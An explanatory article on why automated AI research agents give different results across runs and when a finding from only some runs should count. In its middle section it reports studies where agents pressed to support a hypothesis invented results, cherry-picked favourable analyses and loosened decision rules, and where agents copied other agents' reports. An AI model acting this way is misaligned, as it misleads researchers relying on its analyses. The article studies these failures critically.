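# Should a Finding Count If an Automated Research Agent Produces It on Only Some Runs?

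## What does it mean that an agent finds something on only some runs?

An automated research agent is a computer program that carries out a research task with little or no human help. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produces text piece by piece. Other software lets the model search the web, write and run code, read the output and choose a next step, until it submits a result. Researchers use such agents to analyse data, write software, train other models and look for mathematical proofs. But an agent given the same task twice may return two different results.

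Suppose a researcher has survey data on the habits and blood pressure of 2,000 adults, and asks an agent whether people who nap in the afternoon have lower blood pressure. The researcher runs the agent ten times with identical instructions and data. Three runs report that nappers have lower blood pressure and seven report no effect, so the recurrence rate, the share of runs on which the finding appears, is three in ten. The researcher can't decide what to do from this rate alone, because it could have different causes. The agent may have made mistakes on the three runs or on the seven, or all ten analyses may be competent and differ only on points where statisticians themselves disagree.

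### What happens on a run

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instructions to the reported result. *Can an AI Scientist Really Discover Knowledge*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, counts runs this way. In each run, the model gets the same tools and instructions and explores a simulated world until it submits an answer or runs out of time.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a typical set-up for data analysis. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis in ordinary language and the quantity to estimate, such as how much more likely football referees are to show a red card to a dark-skinned player than to a light-skinned one. It could use a Python session, a command line and a file editor, for at most 250 messages or 60 minutes. It had to decide how to clean the data, which other variables to adjust for and which statistical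 model to fit. It then submitted its code, a written report and a verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis.

Runs vary widely in size. In Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, an agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the hundred to report. The run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A run of the AI scientist Kosmos is much larger, executing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers on average, according to *Kosmos* (2025). Edison Scientific, which makes Kosmos, writes in *Announcing Kosmos* that it often runs the system several times on one objective to sample the avenues it might take, so it doesn't treat variation between runs as a defect.

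### Why two runs differ

The most direct cause is deliberate. A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random. A setting known as the temperature controls how much the draw favours the leading token. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

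*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, which score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and lead to four different actions. The highest-scoring token, which leads the agent to look up the customer's order, has a probability of 0.87 at temperature 0.5, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.45 at temperature 2. So at temperature 1 the agent does something else more than a third of the time.

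A computer generates random draws with an algorithm that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence of draws. Two runs with the same model, text so far, seed and arithmetic would therefore produce the same words.

Even at temperature zero, when the program skips the draw and always takes the top-scoring token, output can vary between runs because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The scores for one user's request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Usually only their last digits change, but that is enough to swap two tokens whose scores are nearly equal.

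*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 test in which researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. Exact repetition is therefore possible, though slower, for anyone who controls the server, which most users of commercial models don't.

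No one controls the web either. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on a research agent, reports that sending a search engine the same query twice at nearly the same moment returned noticeably different results, and that the lists differed even more after a week. Pages appear, change and vanish, and a search company can alter its ranking without notice, which is why *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) calls an exact repeat of a whole run unachievable. It also points out that two runs can take different routes and both reach the right answer. In the nap example, one run might find a paper that recommends adjusting for body weight while another misses it. Something similar may have happened in *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), where an agent wrote 30 research plans from the same document. The plans proposed different models and methods, and the literature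 the agent retrieved also differed.

These small differences tend to grow, because everything an agent has written or read becomes part of the input for its next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that they typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one case, two runs at temperature zero had to add a feature to the Django web framework. Their reasoning matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

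In data analysis, small coding choices can also make runs differ. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models write code to count reappointments to government posts in a Canadian province. The code has to sort the records by date to tell a first appointment from a reappointment, and different sorting methods order tied dates differently. How the code handles missing department names also determines which rows enter the final calculation. Most runs found no significant relationship, as the human analyst had, but the estimates fell into clusters and some had opposite signs. The models wrote their code in one go and never saw its output. An agent that inspects its intermediate results might catch some of these mistakes, but it would also have more points at which its runs could diverge.

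### Three sources of chance

Chance also affects a finding in two places besides the agent, and rerunning the agent affects one more than the other.

One source of chance is the data. The 2,000 adults in the survey are a sample from a large population, and a survey a month later would have reached other people. The nappers in this sample may happen to be unusually healthy. All ten runs read the same file, so this would affect all of them.

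Runs can also differ in the analysis the agent chooses. One run might drop people who take blood-pressure medication while another keeps them and adjusts for it, and both choices are defensible. Miao and colleagues distinguish how a conclusion would change with new data and the same analysis from how it would change with the same data and a new analysis. Even a small choice of analysis can reverse a result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), where 150 agents studied the same stock-market records, computing one measure from absolute rather than signed values moved the median estimate of a yearly trend from +1.6% to −0.6%.

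The remaining source is the seed of a trained model, which matters when the finding is about such a model, say one that predicts blood pressure from habits. Training starts from random numbers and usually shuffles the data, so the same recipe gives a somewhat different model with each seed. Fixing the seed does not always remove this variation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which inexact arithmetic alone caused as much variation in training as a change of seed. Testing a model adds its own noise. To separate this from training noise, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained a coding agent three times with nearly the same settings and also tested one of the trained models twice. Scores on the smaller tests, of 50 to 127 tasks, moved by 2.7 to 5.3 points between training runs, and the paper attributes most of that to testing.

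A rerun is another run on the same data. A replication tests the same claim on newly collected data or data that nobody has used yet.

| Source of chance | In the nap example | Rerun | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which 2,000 adults answered | Stays fixed | Varies |
| Analysis | Whom the agent leaves out, what it adjusts for | Varies | Varies only if the agent starts afresh |
| Seed | Starting point of a model that predicts blood pressure | Varies unless the code sets it | Varies unless the code sets it |

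A rerun also differs from executing the agent's saved code a second time, because the agent chooses its methods anew on every run. Cui and Alexander quote a definition of reproducibility from the US National Academies, "obtaining consistent results with same data and methods". The saved script from one of the three positive runs would pass that test, since it should return the same lower blood pressure each time.

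Rerunning an agent on the same data sample can't remove the chance that comes from which sample it received. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, estimated how much that matters. Agents looked for a variable that forecasts monthly stock returns in simulated data, and each worked on 40 of the samples three times. For the three commercial models, differences between runs on the same sample accounted for 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance in a single verdict, and differences between samples accounted for the rest. The calculation was exploratory and covered only one kind of task, but in it more than half of the variance would remain however many times an agent was rerun on the same sample.

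### What counts as an error

Statisticians have terms for how often a procedure goes wrong, and a study much smaller than the survey can illustrate them. A researcher finds ten pairs of adults, matched for age and weight, in which one person naps and the other doesn't. In nine of the pairs, the napper has the lower blood pressure.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect. Under it, each pair is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability, if there were no effect, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 11 of them contain nine or more heads, so the p-value here is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. People often misread it as the probability that naps have no effect.

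Now suppose the researcher reports an effect whenever nappers have the lower pressure in at least nine of the ten pairs. If naps do nothing, the researcher will still report an effect in 1.1% of such studies, which is the rule's false-positive rate. If naps help enough that the napper has the lower pressure in 80% of pairs, the researcher will detect the effect in 38% of studies, which is the rule's power. Lowering the threshold to eight pairs raises the power to 68% but also raises the false-positive rate to 5.5%. With only ten pairs, the researcher cannot improve one rate without worsening the other.

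An agent's verdict is also a rule of this kind, but its bar is unwritten, so Liu measured it. Among 110 simulated samples with no signal, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that it could beat a simple forecast in 34%, while a conventional regression test falsely detected a signal in 8%. Among samples with the strongest signal, the agent reported success in 74% and the test detected the signal in 56%. The agent had a lower bar than the test, however, and at equal false-positive rates none of the three commercial agents had a clear advantage.

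Three in ten is the share of runs on one dataset that produced the finding, so it is neither a false-positive rate nor power. A false-positive rate is calculated across datasets in which there is nothing to find. An agent could be wrong on 30% of such datasets and still give the same wrong answer in all ten runs on each of those datasets.

### Four kinds of finding

The researcher's difficulty with the naps comes partly from the kind of claim being made. If the task had been to prove a theorem, just one of the three successes in ten runs would have been enough, because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can check a proof line by line without knowing how many attempts failed. Some constructions and numerical solutions can also be checked independently. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a research agent for problems of this type, acknowledges that rerunning a session will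 produce different proposals. But the agent's makers publish each solution with a program that verifies it, so anyone can check the result without running the agent.

A working program comes close to that. Cui and Alexander note that software engineers often count a task as solved if any one of several attempts passes the tests, because they then have the code and the failed attempts don't affect it. But the tests cover only some of the inputs the program will receive, so passing them is weaker evidence than a checked proof.

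The nap finding is a statistical effect, so inspecting the report cannot settle whether it is true. Even if the code has no errors, the estimate could still be a fluke of the sample or of the chosen analysis. The finding's credibility depends on how often the whole procedure produces such reports when there is no effect to find, and that procedure includes the seven runs that found nothing.

When an agent finds a general method, such as a new way to train a model, the claim is that the method will also work on cases nobody has tried yet. One success shows only that it worked on one dataset with one seed. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) asked agents to improve machine-learning models for scientific problems and reran one agent three times on six of the problems. Gains from solid engineering, such as a stronger underlying model, largely recurred on each run, while gains that depended on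 a new insight varied more. A method that the agent finds on only one run in four may still be good. Testing whether it works elsewhere requires new datasets and new seeds, which further runs of the agent on the original problem would not supply.

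## How often do agents reach different conclusions on the same task?

Human researchers also disagree when they analyse the same data, and several large experiments have measured how much. In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias (conventionally, a p-value below 0.05) and nine did not, as Bertran and colleagues recount. In 2022 Breznau and colleagues published a similar experiment in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

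Menkveld and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these studies, in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses about one financial market. The middle half of the teams' estimates covered a range about as wide as a single team's standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. Menkveld and colleagues call this variation between teams "nonstandard errors". It adds uncertainty that a reader of any one team's paper cannot see. The work took about 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, repeated the design with 150 agents for $1,558.

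### Runs with identical instructions

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between agents and people. It reports 20 runs each of two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on Breznau's immigration question and survey data. Claude Code concluded in two runs, and Codex in three, that immigration reduces support for social policy. Eight of 72 human teams had reached that conclusion, so the agents were about as consistent as the people.

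The analyses behind the verdicts differed more. A Claude Code run fitted 53 statistical models on average, a Codex run 18, and a human team 16. Most models in all three groups showed no clear effect in either direction. Among the human teams' models, 22% showed a significant negative effect and 19% a significant positive one. Codex's results were similar, at 23% and 16%, but only 4% of Claude Code's models showed a significant positive effect, compared with 19% that showed a negative one. The distribution of each agent's estimates differed detectably from that of 20 human teams on a scale that combined several outcomes, but not on three of the outcomes, including attitudes to jobs and unemployment.

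Gao and Xiao's agents disagreed more sharply, but only on some questions. All 150 ran on Claude Code, 100 with the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6. They received about seven billion records of trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and estimated how six features of the market had changed between 2015 and 2024. Each agent worked in an isolated copy of the system, because agents in trial runs had found and copied other agents' reports.

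All 150 agents found that the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices on offer, had narrowed. They disagreed about trading volume, for which they were asked only "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both answers can be correct, because the dollar value of trading can grow while fewer shares change hands if the price rises enough.

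A simple way to put these results on one scale is to ask how often two runs picked at random would disagree. If *k* of *n* runs reach one conclusion and the others reach the opposite one, the chance is

2*k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

The share of pairs of runs that reach different conclusions is zero when all runs agree and about 50% when they split evenly. For the ten runs on naps, three of which found an effect, it is 47%.

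| Analysts | Question | Split | Chance that two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 human teams | Are referees biased? | 20 to 9 | 44% |
| 72 human teams | Does immigration reduce support for social policy? | 8 to 64 | 20% |
| 20 Claude Code runs | The same | 2 to 18 | 19% |
| 20 Codex runs | The same | 3 to 17 | 27% |
| 150 Claude Code agents | Did trading volume rise or fall? | 90 to 60 | 48% |
| 150 Claude Code agents | Did the quoted spread rise or fall? | 0 to 150 | 0% |

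How often agents disagree depends heavily on the question. In one session, the same agents working on the same data all agreed on one feature of the market but split almost evenly on another.

Numbers can also vary a good deal while the conclusion stays the same, as in Cui and Alexander's study of government appointments. Its 480 attempts covered 48 combinations of model, instruction style and temperature, ten for each. (One model ignored the temperature, so it had only two distinct settings, with 40 attempts each.) Attempts with identical settings often produced different estimates, even at temperature zero. But only a few attempts could have led a reader to see a significant relationship where the human analyst had found none, and in all of these the model had written the whole analysis as a single script.

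Some of Cui and Alexander's attempts produced no answer. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt when it wrote a single script, but none when it had to write a separate script for each of five steps, because it mishandled a file path at the second step every time. A researcher who counts only the runs that finish would miss such failures.

### Where the disagreement arises

Disagreements in the market study can be traced to particular choices. For each question, the table below gives the median estimate, the width of the range that holds the middle half of the agents' estimates, and the choice that explained the most variance, with figures from Gao and Xiao's later paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree*.

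| Feature of the market | Median change, % a year | Width of middle half, points | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Volatility | +3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realized spread (traders' gross profit) | +4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
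| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure to use | 62% |
| Trading volume | +5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |

Whether agents measured trading volume in dollars or shares explains nearly all the disagreement in their estimates. Agents that made the same choice did the same calculation and got nearly the same number. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points, compared with 10.69 for all agents together.

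But trading volume is an extreme case, and a researcher can't always trace a disagreement to one choice. On three of the six questions, the most influential choice explained only 14% to 21% of the variance. The volatility figure is probably misleading, because agents that made the same choice agreed closely and a few extreme estimates can dominate a variance. But for the realized spread, agents that weighted trades in the same way still differed by one to three points, so other decisions must have mattered too. Alizadeh and colleagues found the same in the immigration data. Fifteen analytic decisions that had mattered most in the human study explained 22% of the variance among the estimates within a Codex run, 2% within a human team and about 1% within a Claude Code run.

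Evidence from physics suggests that agents diverge more when they plan an analysis than when they carry it out. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* compared the 30 plans an agent had written from one document. The researchers scored the overlap between each pair of plans from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and the averages lay between 0.58 and 0.86, depending on the experiment, the model and the part of the plan. They then had the agent carry out a single plan 35 times. For every physical quantity, the middle half of the results spanned a range of less than 1.8% of the median.

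Bertran and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study. The agents could depart from the method where they saw reason to, but their estimates still clustered around the human team's. A detailed plan can therefore remove much of the variation between runs. But the runs would agree just as closely on a bad plan, so their agreement can't show that the plan was right.

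Long runs can also keep producing different results because each one keeps refining its early ideas. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) describes eight runs of one agent on a single programming problem. Their final best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and the gaps remained after much more computing. The researchers asked a language model which of the submitted programs took similar approaches, and used its answers to draw a map of the programs. Programs from the same run tended to stay in one region of the map, so extra time mostly went into improving a first approach, even when another run had found a better one.

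Different models also tend to choose different methods. To judge whether the market had become more efficient, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured autocorrelation, which is how far one price change predicts the next. All the Opus agents used a variance ratio, which tests for the same kind of predictability by comparing price swings over short and long periods. Gao and Xiao then gave the task to 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares. The middle half of their estimates covered only 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents, so someone who had used only Codex would have thought the answer nearly settled.

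The agents also left out methods that people use. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of Menkveld's human teams used relative changes from one period to the next. This may be partly because the agents were asked for an average change per year, which suggests a trend line.

### What instructions, reviews and examples change

The instructions so far have been neutral. Bertran and colleagues tested the effect of non-neutral instructions in 4,946 runs with four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each agent analysed one of three datasets: the red-card records, a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and a long-running survey of American voters.

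The researchers wrote five versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. A fourth told the agent to search through many analyses and present the most favourable one it could defend. The fifth added that maximising the evidence was the agent's main goal, and ended with "I DONT CARE HOW". Even the last two versions forbade inventing data.

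A Claude model acting as an auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It passed 67% of the runs. The rejection rate ranged from 18% for the best model to 48% for the worst, and from 23% under the neutral instructions to 57% under the most insistent ones. A sizeable share of runs may therefore be unsound, apart from any disagreement among the sound ones.

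The instructions had a large effect on the conclusions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most insistent version than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the voter survey and 66 in the programming trial. Rejecting faulty runs reduced these differences but did not eliminate them. Most of the change came from the two versions that told the agent to look for support, while calling the hypothesis likely or unlikely made a modest difference. The differences therefore show how much an agent's conclusions can shift when someone asks it to find a result, and reruns with neutral instructions should differ much less.

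Alizadeh and colleagues tried both kinds of pressure on the immigration question. When they described the researcher to the agent as someone who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, supporting verdicts rose from two to five of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. Changes that small could easily be due to chance. When they told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis, supporting verdicts rose from three to five for Codex and from two to 18 for Claude Code.

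Claude Code's estimates hardly changed when its verdicts did. The share of its models with a significant negative effect rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Claude Code changed how it turned estimates into a verdict. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans set a rule in advance, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. Under the new instructions, only eight plans had such a rule, and the agent declared support in at least ten of the 12 runs without one.

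Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that bias affected interpretation but not estimation. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they counted every model fitted in a run, including those the agent did not rely on. An agent could fit the same 50 models as before but base its report on the three most favourable. The overall distribution would not change, but the researcher reading the report would still get a biased estimate. A rule fixed before the analysis would guard against this. Searching among analyses also creates false findings when nobody has asked for a particular answer, and a later section covers the mathematics of that problem.

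Gao and Xiao used two further rounds to test whether feedback would bring the runs' estimates closer together. In the first, each agent received written reviews of its report from two AI reviewers and could revise it. Although 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, the spread of estimates stayed almost the same on every question. Across all six questions, 28% moved closer to the median estimate and 36% moved further away.

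Next, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports, which had a much larger effect. Where agents settled on one kind of measure, the spread of their estimates fell by 80% to 99%. Of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation, 62 switched to the variance ratio that the top reports used.

This looks more like copying than persuasion, most clearly for trading volume. After reading the reports, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most agents should have moved in the same direction. On two of the six questions, the overall spread grew because the reports introduced new methods that only some agents adopted.

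Among Menkveld's human teams, the spread fell by 47% across four stages, from independent analysis to a final updated estimate. The middle stages included both reviews and the best papers, so the figure doesn't show that human reviews work better than AI reviews. The practical lesson for agents is to keep runs separate until each has reported, because once agents have read one another's work, their agreement is weak evidence about the question.

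### Tasks with a known answer

Nobody knows the true answers in the studies above, so disagreement between runs does not show which ones were wrong. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) avoid this problem because their makers know the answers in advance.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 published findings about the behaviour of language models, giving them only the research question and checking whether their conclusions matched the original paper's. Each agent tried each task three times. The best agent averaged 46.7 out of 100, and its scores varied widely between runs. On one task its mean was 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and one zero would give. Most of the runs date from August 2025 and used much weaker models than today's, so the low average is out of date, but tests of newer models suggest that the wide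 variation may persist.

Those tests come from *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), whose benchmark has 80 simulated systems, such as two populations of microbes that compete for a hidden food supply. An agent has a budget for experiments and must write equations that describe the system. It solves the system if its equations predict the results of new experiments to within a set error. Two cheaper models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, tried each of the 80 systems three times. Two leading models, GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tried each of 20 systems three times.

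When the first attempt succeeded, a repeat also succeeded 70% of the time for the cheaper models and 85% for the leading models. When the first attempt failed, a repeat succeeded 6% of the time for the cheaper models and 30% for the leading ones. So a first success was a fairly good sign that a second would follow, but a first failure was a much weaker sign of another failure for the leading models than for the cheaper ones.

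By the measure used for the human teams, two attempts by the same model on the same system had different outcomes 11% of the time for the cheaper models and 25% of the time for the leading models. A little of this variation came from the data, because each repeat added new random noise to the measurements.

Most of this variation doesn't appear in total scores. DeepSeek solved 18, 18 and 16 of the 80 systems in its three rounds, but it solved 14 systems on some attempts and not on others, and the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. A stable benchmark score therefore doesn't show that an agent will reproduce its individual findings.

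### Where variation peaks

Cai and colleagues offer an explanation for why the stronger models were less consistent. When a task is far too easy or far too hard for an agent, its runs agree because they all succeed or all fail. Runs should differ most on tasks at the edge of what the agent can do, where small differences early on decide whether it succeeds. Cai and colleagues add that better models won't make the variation disappear, because researchers will give them harder problems.

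Their own research tasks were too expensive to repeat often enough, so they tested the idea on a puzzle called MAX-3-SAT. It consists of a long list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and the aim is to set the variables so that as few conditions as possible fail. Adding variables makes the puzzle harder. Three small language models tried puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables, usually 32 times at each size. The score of a run was

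*h* = (*u*_random − *u*_agent) / (*u*_random − *u*_solver),

where each *u* is a number of failed conditions: for random guessing, for the agent, and for a good conventional solver. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 matches the solver. For all three models the spread between runs was largest when the average score was about 0.5, and it shrank towards both ends.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable because the scores have a limited range. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and their average is *a*, their variance cannot exceed *a*(1 − *a*). The standard deviation can be at most 0.22 when the average is 0.05, but it can reach 0.5 when the average is 0.5. Scores therefore cannot vary much when nearly all runs fail or nearly all succeed. The experiment does show that runs differed when the average was near the middle, where every run could have scored exactly half. But it covers only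 one kind of puzzle and three small models, so it is weak evidence for a claim about research in general.

The benchmark results mostly fit the argument. On one FIRE-Bench task, which asked whether language models show racial bias in medicine, two of the agents scored zero on all three runs. The original researchers had removed every mention of race from patients' notes, then added one racial label at a time. None of the agents did this, and their runs agreed because they all made the same mistake.

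The simulated systems provide a better test because they involve newer models and more repeats. DeepSeek and Gemini succeeded in about a fifth of their attempts and failed every attempt on most systems. GPT succeeded in 62% of its attempts and Claude in 48%, both close to half, and their outcomes varied more across repeats. Cai and colleagues would predict this pattern, but the comparison is not exact because the leading models tried only a quarter of the systems.

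An average success rate doesn't show which tasks a model solves on only some attempts, however. If GPT had had the same 62% chance of success on each of its 20 systems, about 14 of them should have shown a mix of successes and failures over three attempts, but only eight did. It solved another eight every time and failed the other four every time. So even a model with a middling success rate can be quite predictable on most individual tasks.

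The agents split over trading volume because the question had two reasonable meanings, which the argument about ability does not explain. Adding up dollars and counting shares are both easy for these agents, and those within each group did the calculation almost identically. The instructions defined the quoted spread, and the agents agreed on its direction. A better model might make fewer mistakes with the nap survey, such as misreading a column. But it would still have to decide whether to leave out people who take blood-pressure medication, and if the instructions don't settle that, equally competent runs can keep giving different answers.

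## When is one successful run enough?

If competent runs can keep giving different answers, a researcher who accepts only what most runs report will reject some true findings. One response is to ignore the recurrence rate. The rate measures how likely the agent is to hit on an idea. Whether to accept the idea depends on the evidence for it, which can be just as good if the idea came up on one run in a thousand as if it came up on all of them. People already judge human work this way. Mathematicians failed for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody counts those failures against the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Rarity could even be a good sign, because people have probably already had the ideas that every run reaches.

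### Discovery and justification

This argument relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction, in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, which is the reasons for accepting it. His example was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how they present it in public. Reichenbach left the study of discovery to psychologists and thought the theory of knowledge should deal only with justification.

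Carl Hempel's *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed by a fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained which compounds benzene forms, not because of the daydream. By the same reasoning, the fact that an agent reached a finding erratically is no reason to reject it.

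Later philosophers questioned the distinction between discovery and justification. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), doubted that it fits real research, where scientists test and revise an idea while still forming it. Paul Hoyningen-Huene pointed out in 1987 that several distinctions go by the same name. Discovery need not come before justification, but how someone reached a claim and whether it has good support remain separate questions.

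A more serious objection for research agents comes from statistics. Deborah Mayo argued in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that how a researcher picks a hypothesis can change how well the data test it. Suppose an agent tries many analyses of the nap survey and reports the one that shows an effect. It would probably have found such an analysis even if naps did nothing, so the result is a weak test, and a reader who doesn't know about the search can't see that. Some Bayesian statisticians disagree, because they think the support that data give a hypothesis depends only on how probable the data are under it and under its rivals. But they too would want to know whether the agent had left out unfavourable results, which the report of one successful run may not show.

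A researcher can ignore how much an agent searched before it succeeded only when no amount of searching could have produced the same evidence for a false claim. A valid proof meets that condition because no false statement has one, but an agent that tries enough analyses can get a small p-value from pure noise.

### Results that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, shows how little the history of a search can matter. It concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, two points that are close enough together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that no two points then land on the same spot, however far apart they are.

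In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Terence Tao sets it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The map has three variables and its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm part of this by hand. The last coordinate of the output is

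2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*,

which at the second point comes to 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The other coordinates and the determinant take longer, but the method is the same.

Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification", but he thinks a brute-force search for the map would have been very unlikely to succeed. The determinant for a map of this size could have 1,329 terms that vary from point to point, and every one of them has to cancel. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026), and other people confirmed it with a similar program called Lean. The determinant would still be −2 even if Fable had produced nonsense on 999 earlier runs.

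On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts cover about 9% of them. About 45% of the papers came with proofs written in code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs among mathematicians. Because a computer can check those proofs, whether they count doesn't depend on how many other problems the model failed to solve.

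The remaining 400 or so papers depend on human readers to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a single sign error in one broke its argument and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. It also revised 14 others, some of them to repair proofs. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected readers to find more errors. OpenAI had met the same difficulty in February with a model's attempts at ten research problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Until experts have reviewed a proof, the model's general success rate is part of the evidence about whether the proof is sound.

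### The chance of at least one success

Researchers who test AI models on programming problems often use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An agent that proves a theorem on average once in 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of proving it at least once in 1,000 runs, and a 95% chance in about 3,000. If runs are cheap and proofs can be checked reliably, a very low recurrence rate only makes a proof more expensive to find.

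In practice nobody knows *p*. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI popularised a way to estimate pass@k from a set of test runs in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate is the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, include a success:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With three proofs in ten runs, the estimate for two attempts is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. The estimate applies to one problem at a time. An agent that always solves half its problems and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 50%, but further attempts gain it nothing.

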